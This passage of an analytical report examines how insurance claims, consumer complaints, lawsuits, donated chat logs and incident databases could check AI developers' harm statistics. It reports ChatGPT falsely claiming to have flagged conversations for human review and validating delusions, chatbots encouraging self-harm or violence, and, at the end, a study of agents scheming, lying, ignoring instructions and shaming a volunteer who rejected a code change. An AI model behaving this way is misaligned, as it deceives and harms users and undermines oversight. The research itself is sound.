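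Business ties between insurers and developers are getting closer. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes a partnership that covers insurance, claims handling, vehicle recovery and safety research, starting in Germany. Allianz will probably have excellent data on Waymo's crashes, but it will also want to keep Waymo as a client, so an independent researcher with access to the claims files would be a better judge of Waymo's safety.

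The comparison also needs an update. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (June 2026) still relies on the study of 25.3 million miles for its claims comparison, although it notes that Waymo had driven 170.7 million by the end of 2025. A new count could narrow the range for injury claims from 27 percentage points to about 7, as the hypothetical row in the table shows. It could also show whether the advantage has lasted as Waymo has expanded.

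### AI losses in older policies

Waymo's insurer knows that every claim against Waymo's driverless cars involves an automated vehicle. Claims that involve language models are much harder to identify because most of the policies that might pay for them don't mention AI. Insurers call this *silent coverage*. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that silent coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agent risks in March 2026.

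The table shows which policies might pay for some common losses. Most examples follow commentaries by the law firms Jones Day (2026) and Fenwick. The last column is a guess at how an adjuster might describe the claim.

| Loss | Policy that might pay | Likely description |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system exposes customers' personal data | Cyber | Data breach |
| AI software gives a business client wrong results | Technology errors and omissions, a form of professional liability | Software error |
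| A doctor relies on a chatbot and misses a diagnosis | Medical malpractice | Missed diagnosis |
| A company's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury |
| A company exaggerates its AI abilities to investors | Directors and officers | Securities claim |

To count AI claims, an insurer would have to reread files from these departments, and many files wouldn't mention the AI. Lawsuits are easier to count because they are public. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from 2024. They also searched a litigation database at George Washington University and found only 173 suits over generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from 2023 through 2025. The two counts evidently use different definitions or sources. The 173 include copyright disputes, which have little to do with harm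 to users.

### Exclusions and new AI policies

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their older policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy language that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes one that removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A business with this exclusion in its general liability policy probably couldn't claim if its chatbot's advice injured a customer.

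W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. Sources disagree about what share of such filings US regulators have approved. Trout and colleagues put it at over 80%, while Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports over 41%, with less than 1% rejected. Many filings may still have been pending when the lower figure came out. An insurer with an approved exclusion also may not have added it to its customers' policies. In July, Carrier Management (2026) reported that nobody may know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

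AI exclusions in general liability policies will distort any count of AI claims. If insurers received 100 valid AI claims a year and then added the exclusion to half their policies, the number they paid might fall to about 50 even if AI had become no safer. A developer could cite the drop as evidence of safety. To interpret the trend, a researcher would need to know how many policies had the exclusion each year, and preferably how many claims insurers refused because of it.

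Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI, or add AI cover to a cyber policy. Trout and colleagues describe separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million for losses such as invented information, data leaks and copyright infringement. Claims on these policies would be much easier to count. However, the policies are expensive and often narrow, and their buyers may be unusually careful or unusually exposed to risk.

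Claims data may still omit some of the losses that matter most for checking a developer. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model, because a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses pay to build on. With this exclusion, a business whose AI agent deleted a database would get paid if its own settings had caused the error but not if the model had, so it would have a financial reason to blame its settings. Adjusters would need detailed logs to establish the cause, and those logs would be very useful to anyone studying the model's safety.

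### An incident index built from poor data

In an appendix, Trout and colleagues try to measure whether generative AI has become safer per unit of use, much as road safety researchers track deaths per mile. Their incident index combines four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories
- figures from OpenAI on reports it received and content it acted on
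- figures from Anthropic on banned accounts and reports to a child protection organization
- the lawsuits from the George Washington University database

The researchers divide each series by its own 2023 value and then average the results, because adding up news stories and banned accounts, which are not equivalent, would make little sense. This way, a series that goes from 10 to 30 counts as much as one that goes from 10,000 to 30,000. They do the same for use, with the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending, which they count twice to balance the consumer figures.

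From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index rose to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

The researchers then removed one series at a time to see whether any single source drove the result. The decline ranged from 69% to 89%. When they removed two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. In the exception, they removed the news-based incidents and the lawsuits, which left only the developers' figures, and the incident index rose to 146 times its 2023 value. The researchers attribute this rise largely to missing data. OpenAI's series has only partial data for 2023, and Anthropic's has no usable starting value.

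These gaps also seem to affect the main result. Removing one series from a simple average of four can raise the average by at most a third, but removing the AI Incident Database raises the incident index by 58%, from 3.77 to 5.94. The missing values must therefore have changed the weight of each series, so the 80% is less reliable than the repeated tests suggest.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge the biases in these data. News-based incident counts rise when the public pays more attention to AI, but reporters may lose interest in failures that have become routine. They suspect that the second effect is much larger. If so, the true number of incidents has grown faster than the index shows. The number of lawsuits depends on what lawyers think they can win. The developers' figures include both harm that occurred and harm that the companies prevented, and they rise when developers put more effort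 into detection.

The only comparison that uses one company's data for both incidents and use shows a much smaller decline. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's incident series grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so incidents per message fell about 12%. The main index's 80% fall over two years is equivalent to about 56% a year. Better detection at OpenAI could explain the difference, but so could the main index's usage measures, which include business spending that grew 25-fold.

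Trout and colleagues conclude that use has grown much faster than incidents, but that their data can't support stronger claims. That conclusion is reasonable for the incidents they could count. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops a certification standard for AI agents and would benefit from a larger AI insurance market. Their index also can't serve as an independent check on OpenAI or Anthropic, since two of its four incident series come from those companies.

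### Could insurers check developers' claims regularly?

Insurers would first have to record the same facts about every AI claim, including the product and version, the type of harm, the cause and the date. They would then have to combine their records, because a single insurer may have too few claims to detect a change. Suppose a developer says that a new model makes half as many costly errors. If one insurer's claims fell from 10 to 5 in a year, that would be weak evidence, because a drop at least that large would occur about 15% of the time if nothing had changed. A drop from 40 to 20 across several insurers would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

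Trout and colleagues write that American law generally allows insurers to pool claims data and that the main obstacle is competition. An insurer with better data on a new risk can set better prices, so it has little reason to share. Cyber insurers kept their data separate for years before several large ones formed a joint data company, CyberAcuView, in 2021. AI insurers may give up less by sharing, because AI changes so quickly that claims data soon lose their value.

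After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, anesthesiologists' professional society and insurers began to pool confidential claims files and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths from anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, although better equipment and training probably contributed too. The files were useful mainly for finding causes of harm rather than calculating rates.

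AI insurers would also need a denominator to calculate a rate. State regulators could require them to report how many AI policies they have sold, as they already do for cyber insurance, but that count wouldn't measure usage, since one policyholder may use an agent a thousand times as much as another. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage data from the model providers. This would help insurers set prices, but an outside check would depend on the developer's data, as with Waymo's mileage. Insurers could partly avoid this by collecting usage logs or bills from their policyholders.

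The strongest reason for doubt is that most people harmed by a chatbot have no policy that covers the harm. Someone who loses a marriage after months of delusional conversations can't claim for it. If their health insurer pays for a hospital stay, the bill won't mention the chatbot. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurers cover only 1% to 10% of all losses even in cyber insurance, a much older market. The share for harm to chatbot users is probably far smaller.

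Some of these cases may reach insurers through lawsuits. If a family sues a developer over a suicide, the developer may ask its liability insurer to pay, and Trout and colleagues expect that some wrongful death cases could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. The insurer's claim files could contain chat logs and medical records that no survey or hospital study has. But the files would cover a few severe cases, arrive years late and probably remain confidential, so researchers could not use them to check a figure like OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania.

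Insurers are better placed to check what developers report about AI agents that businesses use. A deleted database or a mistaken payment has a cost and a date, often leaves a log, and gives the business a reason to file a claim. If a developer said its agents rarely caused such losses, pooled claims could, within a year or two, set a minimum for the true number. This would require policies that cover failures of the underlying model, which many insurers would prefer to exclude.

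## Complaints, app-store reviews and accounts submitted by users

People who believe a chatbot has harmed them can report it even if they have no insurance and have never seen a doctor. They post app-store reviews, complain to consumer agencies, sue, fill in forms run by support groups, and give researchers copies of their chats. These accounts usually name the product, and some arrive within days of the harm. As with other voluntary reports, researchers can't calculate a harm rate from them.

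| Record | Who holds it | Who can see it | Does it name the product? | Does it give a date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App-store review | The app store | Anyone | The app and sometimes its version, but rarely the AI model | Date of the review, rarely of the harm |
| Complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC | Law enforcement agencies; others can request copies without personal details | Usually the company or product | Date of the complaint; some writers also date the harm |
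| Lawsuit | The court and the parties | Anyone can read most filings, but some evidence stays sealed | Yes, often with the model | Yes, as the plaintiff alleges it |
| Support-group form | The group | Researchers with whom the group shares it | Yes, but rarely the version | If the writer fills it in |
| Donated chat log | The user and the researchers | Usually only the researchers | Often | Often, if the file includes timestamps |

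### Harms that developers may not be counting

The FTC keeps consumer complaints in its Consumer Sentinel database, which also includes complaints from groups such as the Better Business Bureau. The database held about 200 complaints about major AI companies, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. The FTC uses complaints to spot trends and decide what to investigate, but doesn't respond to each one.

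For *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, Gizmodo requested one year of FTC complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Some were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel. One person reported that a puppy got sick after they followed bad feeding instructions, and another reported burned skin after following bad instructions for cleaning a washing machine. In March 2025 a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She contacted the FTC because she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI. At least seven complaints since November 2022 alleged severe delusions, paranoia or emotional crises, according to *Several users reportedly complain to FTC that ChatGPT is causing psychological harm*.

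Complaints can also reveal harms that a developer's categories leave out. One user told the FTC that after OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o in 2025, they shook uncontrollably and could eat only soup, and their psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. OpenAI's figures on how well its newer model responds to people in distress would not include this harm, because it came from losing the old model, not from a bad reply by the new one.

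FedScoop (2025) could not verify the complaints it obtained, and some clearly blame the wrong company. One came from a victim of a job scam that used a web address containing "openai", so a keyword search would count it as a complaint about OpenAI. Several writers also offer ChatGPT's "admissions" as proof of wrongdoing, which is weak evidence because chatbots can generate false confessions. One person in Washington State called their complaint "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote part of it.

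### Reviews of a companion app

App-store reviews are much more numerous, so researchers can follow them over time. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. They collected 154,315 English reviews posted on the US Google Play store between September 2017 and October 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, they used software to select the 35,105 with a negative tone. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240 of those as false positives, which left 800.

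Of the 800 reviews, 177 described the chatbot persisting with sexual behavior, often after the user objected. Another 106 described unwanted exchanges of photos, and 85 described failed safety measures, such as a "friend" setting that the chatbot ignored. In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors.

The 800 reviews are 0.5% of all those collected, but this is not the share of Replika users who experienced harassment. The count also misses some complaints. To save money, the researchers removed reviews longer than 68 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have included the most detailed accounts. Human readers checked only the reviews that the model had flagged, not the other 34,000.

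The trend is more informative. The share of reviews that complained of harassment peaked at 2.97% in December 2022. (The paper gives the year as 2023, but its data end before then.) Replika's avatars began sending selfies around September 2022, and male avatars began sending erotic ones that December. News coverage of Replika's sexual behavior came after the peak, so it probably didn't cause the rise.

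Complaints fell after Italy's data protection agency acted against Replika and the developer restricted sexual features. This is fairly good evidence that the product changes mattered, although the fall is harder to interpret than the rise. If users who missed the erotic features posted many angry reviews, the share of reviews about harassment would fall even if the chatbot harassed just as many people. Monthly counts of both kinds of review would help settle this.

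### Why complaint counts are not rates

Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people in January and 2% of them complain to an agency, so the agency receives 20 complaints. The table shows three possibilities for February.

| | People harmed | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| February, after a news story doubles the share who complain | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| February, after a bad update doubles the harm | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
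| February, after a safety update halves the harm and heavy news coverage quadruples the share who complain | 500 | 8% | 40 |

The agency sees complaints double in all three cases, even though harm has fallen by half in the last one. It could learn more by asking people when the harm began. A news story will prompt some people to report harm from months earlier, while a bad update should produce mostly reports of recent harm.

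Complaints also rise with the number of users, even if the risk to each user stays the same. A button inside the chatbot would probably attract many more reports than a government web form, and a chatbot that drafts the complaint makes filing easier still. Reviews can also be skewed, because a developer can ask for a rating just after a pleasant conversation and a competitor can pay for hostile reviews. An app store can delete reviews it considers fake or abusive, and a researcher who downloads the reviews a year later may not know which ones are missing.

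Most people who have a bad experience don't complain. In Gallup's survey, 11% of recent users of AI for health information had received advice they believed was unsafe. That is probably several million Americans, but in one year the FTC received only 93 complaints about ChatGPT on any subject. Severely harmed people may be even less likely to complain, just as they are less likely to answer a survey.

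### A study of 185 accounts

Relatives can report some cases that the affected person would not. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed submissions to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that AI has harmed them. The group collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers started with 237 responses and removed duplicates, blanks and those with too little detail. That left 95 accounts from affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two clinicians coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

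Clear descriptions of delusions appeared in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%), and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme, found in 47 of the 102, was that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 accounts, 105 mentioned isolation, 61 the breakdown of a relationship, 39 a hospital admission, 31 the loss of a job and four a death by suicide. Only 55 mentioned seeing a health professional, so many of these people may never have appeared in the hospital records that other researchers search.

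The first two clinicians agreed 71% of the time on whether delusions were present, before the third stepped in. The writers could also have left out outcomes that occurred, so these counts may be too low even for the 185 people.

The two groups of writers gave very different pictures.

| Mentioned in the account | Affected people | Relatives and others |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight (not recognizing that one is ill) | 22% | 60% |
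| Hospital admission | 20% | 22% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |

Some of these differences come from what each group can see. A wife may notice that her husband has stopped seeing his friends, but she probably hasn't read his chats. Others arise because the relatives' version of the form asked directly about isolation but not about earlier diagnoses. The study's overall figure of 32% with previous mental illness is therefore probably too low, and the 55% among people who wrote about themselves is a better estimate for this sample.

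The accounts can't be used to rank products by safety. ChatGPT appeared in 126 of them and Gemini in eight, about 16 times as many, although ChatGPT had less than twice as many American adult users as Gemini in Pew's survey. ChatGPT may have been more harmful, or its users may have spent more time with it. But the form for relatives listed ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI by name, while anyone reporting Gemini had to choose "Other" and type it in. Families who had read news stories about ChatGPT may also have been more likely to look for a support group.

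The dates are similarly hard to interpret. Only 86 accounts said when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The update could explain some of the cases, but the form opened in August 2025, and people tend to report recent events. Anyone harmed shortly before the form closed had little time to recover, find the group and write. A form open since 2024 would have tested the update's effect much better.

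The researchers rightly describe their results as an early safety signal, not as evidence of how common the harm is or what caused it. A health agency could reasonably start asking about chatbots after reading these accounts, but it could not calculate a rate from them.

### What lawsuits add

Lawsuits usually contain more detail about the product and the alleged cause. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new form of mathematics. The amended complaint from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges that he used ChatGPT without trouble for nearly two years, that it changed without warning and drew him into delusions in May 2025, and that OpenAI had cut back safety testing to release its product sooner. These claims are specific enough to check, but they come from lawyers who need to show that OpenAI was at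 fault.

The number of lawsuits depends heavily on lawyers' decisions. Two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, so a monthly count would jump even though the alleged harm happened earlier. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI to give other plaintiffs a model to follow. If he is right, suits could multiply without any increase in harm.

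Many lawsuits end before a trial can test the plaintiff's account against evidence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.ai. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the parties settled without announcing any payment, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot caused the death.

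The most useful part of a lawsuit for checking a developer's figures may be the internal documents it makes public. The public learned through a court case how Instagram's harm survey worked. Government agencies can also demand such records. In October 2026 the FTC issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

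### Checking Allan Brooks's transcript

With a full transcript, an outsider can check whether each safeguard that a developer describes worked in that conversation. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read all of Brooks's chats with ChatGPT, which ran to more than a million words over about three weeks. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes what he found.

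When Brooks realized that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, it told him that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. It later claimed to have submitted several "critical flags". Adler knew that ChatGPT could not do this when he worked at OpenAI, but found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether that had changed. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could not escalate conversations for review.

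A Pennsylvania user described a very similar failure to the FTC in April 2025, before Brooks's crisis. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told the user that it was contacting human support every hour, then later said it had contacted nobody. The complaint is hard to verify by itself, but the Brooks transcript makes it much more believable, and the user filed it too early to have copied the news stories about Brooks.

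Adler also tested the conversation with classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public, according to Futurism. In his sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, as Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler concluded that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process.

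The transcript supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second, because it can't show what OpenAI's internal systems recorded. It is also unclear how unusual these percentages are. ChatGPT may have agreed with many other users nearly as often in harmless conversations, such as planning a holiday or writing a cover letter. Running the same classifiers on a sample of those conversations would show whether they can distinguish a case like Brooks's.

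Brooks had also written to OpenAI's support staff several times and described the psychological harm. According to Adler, their replies were mostly generic and included advice on personalization settings. This matters for interpreting OpenAI's figures, because a company that doesn't recognize a user's detailed report of harm will probably undercount harm in its own complaint records.

OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions. Researchers could test this by checking transcripts of long conversations about delusions with a current model for break reminders and referrals to professional help. One transcript without them would prove that the safeguards sometimes fail, but not how often.

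*About Chatbot Psychosis*, by Raicu, quotes a post in which Adler warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The chats that users share are also a skewed sample, because people who had a bad experience have more reason to share them.

### Chat logs from 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, applied a similar approach to 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They recruited some participants through an online survey and received other logs through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions, which is why all 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking.

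The researchers wrote definitions for 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a Google Gemini model label every message. In a check of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78%. For the most sensitive categories, two researchers read every message the model flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

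More than a third of the flags for violence were false alarms, even in logs from people in serious trouble. In ordinary traffic, where real cases are much rarer, the share of false alarms would probably be higher.

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. After they expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but the introduction and a chart give a third.) These percentages come from conversations that went badly, so they can't be compared directly with a developer's average across all users. They still show that the safeguards failed repeatedly with real people, while a simulated test can only indicate that they might.

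The researchers could not tell from the logs whether newer models are safer. About 12% of the chats were with GPT-5, too few to draw conclusions about how it differs from GPT-4o, although GPT-5 still showed sycophancy. To test OpenAI's claim of a 65% to 80% drop in bad replies, researchers would need logs from many more users of both models, recruited in the same way and regardless of whether the chatbot had harmed them.

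Researchers also have to check whether the same person appears in several sources. The Human Line Project supplied both the 185 accounts and some of these chat logs, and Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping them find participants. Some participants had also told their stories to journalists. Brooks's case appears in news articles, a lawsuit and Adler's analysis, so adding up the records would count him at least three times. Names and exact dates would make duplicates easier to find, but researchers usually work without them to protect the people who submitted the records.

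## AI incident databases and legally required incident reports

Editors of public incident databases try to avoid double counting by gathering every article, lawsuit and post about an event into one entry. Researchers mostly use three of these databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a nonprofit; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization; and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. No AI developer controls them, so they count as outside sources. But they mainly cover events that journalists chose to write about, and a few entries repeat developers' own figures.

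### How the databases find, merge and label cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching for incidents. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new incident or one already in the database. By mid-2026 the AIID had 1,460 incidents. Its definition of an incident covers an "alleged harm or near harm event", so an entry doesn't establish that anyone was harmed.

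The OECD's monitor is automated and much larger. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news. By mid-2026 the monitor had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so if a family sues months after a death, the monitor may record the lawsuit as a second incident.

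AIAAIC's entries, like the AIID's, are chosen individually. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these two databases with the OECD's monitor in September 2026. Removing duplicates and reports without actual harm left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, and the other 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor.

The labels on the entries can also be misleading. The OECD monitor lists the whole Danish study of psychiatric records as one incident, titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*. The entry includes an AI-generated claim that chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The study found 38 patients with potentially harmful chatbot use, which does not support that claim. Counting the entry as one case would also be wrong,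 since it could represent 38 harmed people or none.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and disclose it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to meet the database's definition of an incident.

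Even modest losses add up over six filters. The table illustrates this with invented pass rates for two kinds of harm, each starting with 1,000 cases. The first is dramatic and public, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, and 90% of cases pass each filter. The second is private and gradual, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, and 60% pass each filter.

| Cases left after each filter | Dramatic harm (90% pass) | Gradual harm (60% pass) |
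|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | 900 | 600 |
| Someone recognizes the role of AI | 810 | 360 |
| A record exists and survives | 729 | 216 |
| The record reaches someone who reports it | 656 | 130 |
| The database picks up the report | 590 | 78 |
| The report fits the definition | 531 | 47 |

The two harms are equally common, but the database has 11 times as many entries for the first. Trends are just as sensitive to the share of harms that pass each filter. If that share rose from 60% to 65% for gradual harms, perhaps because reporters had become more interested in chatbots, the count would rise from 47 to 75, an increase of about 60% with no change in the number of people harmed.

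The actual share of AI incidents that enter databases is unknown. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a US chatbot's shocking reply is very likely to be recorded if it goes viral. They think a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country probably never will be, because no single victim has the means to pursue it and no journalist writes about it.

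### From 85 entries to four cases

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use the databases to find out whether chatbots were getting better or worse at handling self-harm. They searched the OECD's monitor for US incidents in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Without duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These are too few to show a trend, even though the raw count rose almost tenfold.

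A language model estimated how many instances of harm each entry in the AI Incident Database described, and the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of that increase, and one of them is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Anyone who used this total to check OpenAI's figure would partly be comparing the figure with itself.

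For their main estimate, the researchers combined OpenAI's 0.15% figure with user counts and the company's test results on how often its models reply badly. They estimated that US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a bad reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad reply would have fallen from 60% to about a third. The method is transparent and the improvement may be real, but the estimate can't confirm OpenAI's numbers because it is calculated from them. The incident databases provided only a minimum, which was too low to affect the result much.

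### Incidents that companies left out of their securities filings

Databases are more useful for finding kinds of harm that a company doesn't mention. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to describe their material risks (those a reasonable investor would consider important), and they may be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these descriptions included the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems had been involved in.

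The researchers first had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assign each incident to one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and identify the companies that had provided or used the system. Next, the model looked for the same 24 types in the filings of 328 companies. It agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. Finally, the researchers compared each incident with the company's filings before and after it, which was possible for 1,901 incidents.

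In 950 of these (50%), the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. In 845 (44%), it disclosed the risk both before and after. In 99 (5%), it added the risk only afterwards, and in seven it dropped a risk it had disclosed earlier.

The share left out of investor filings depends heavily on who bears the harm. It was 33% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, and 98% for harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. A serious harm to the public can cost the company little, so leaving it out of a filing for investors may be legal.

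The share of incidents left out fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, which suggests that disclosure has improved. But the test is lenient, because one general sentence about a type of risk counts as disclosing every later incident of that type. Some of the improvement may just reflect longer lists of standard warnings. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), and only 23 incidents led to a revision that named the product, technology or harm involved.

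The 50% figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. The share of cases in which companies had given no relevant warning falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

The study excludes private companies, which is its most important limit for checking AI developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was registered with the SEC, so the sample omits both, even though OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no registered company. The sample also has the databases' bias toward large companies that English-language media cover.

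Securities filings contain no harm rates, so the comparison can't test one. The same method could still help check a developer's choice of which categories to measure. OpenAI's October 2025 figures covered psychosis and mania, suicidal planning, and emotional attachment. A researcher could collect every recorded incident involving ChatGPT and count those that fall outside these three categories. This would show which harms OpenAI's figures leave out, though not how common those harms are.

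### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers coded each incident by the type of harm and the main failure behind it.

Sexualization was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131, compulsive use with 79, and self-harm with 69. Jiao and colleagues warn that this order reflects what gets reported. When a fake nude image spreads through a school, parents and police have a distinct event to act on, but a child may grow dependent on a chatbot without any such event.

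Coding rules also affect the totals. The best-known chatbot case in the collection is the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.ai. The researchers coded it by its outcome, as a loss of life, so it is not among the 409 incidents of psychological harm.

One of their examples shows that any harm rate a developer calculates per user leaves out victims who never used the product. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so a developer that reported the share of its users who came to harm would miss all of them, however good its detection was.

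Jiao and colleagues conclude that failures in how people deploy and govern AI systems matter more for children than defects in the models. They attribute 779 incidents (59%) to the first cause and 196 (15%) to the second. That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the two coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions.

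News reports also include little about what happened inside a model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases usually lack the records needed to find a cause, such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history. For example, a journalist can easily see that a school let children use an unsuitable chatbot, but perhaps only the developer knows that an update the week before had made the chatbot worse.

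### Incidents from users' public posts

Some harms are too technical or too small to make the news. If an AI coding agent deletes a week of a programmer's work against instructions, reporters may not cover it, but the programmer may well post a screenshot. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for such posts. They looked for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that users or developers don't want, and for related behavior such as lying or ignoring direct instructions.

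The researchers started with 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how strong and serious the evidence was. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or higher, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

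Most of these were minor or only partly documented. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, and only one scored 8. In that case, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software package. When a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

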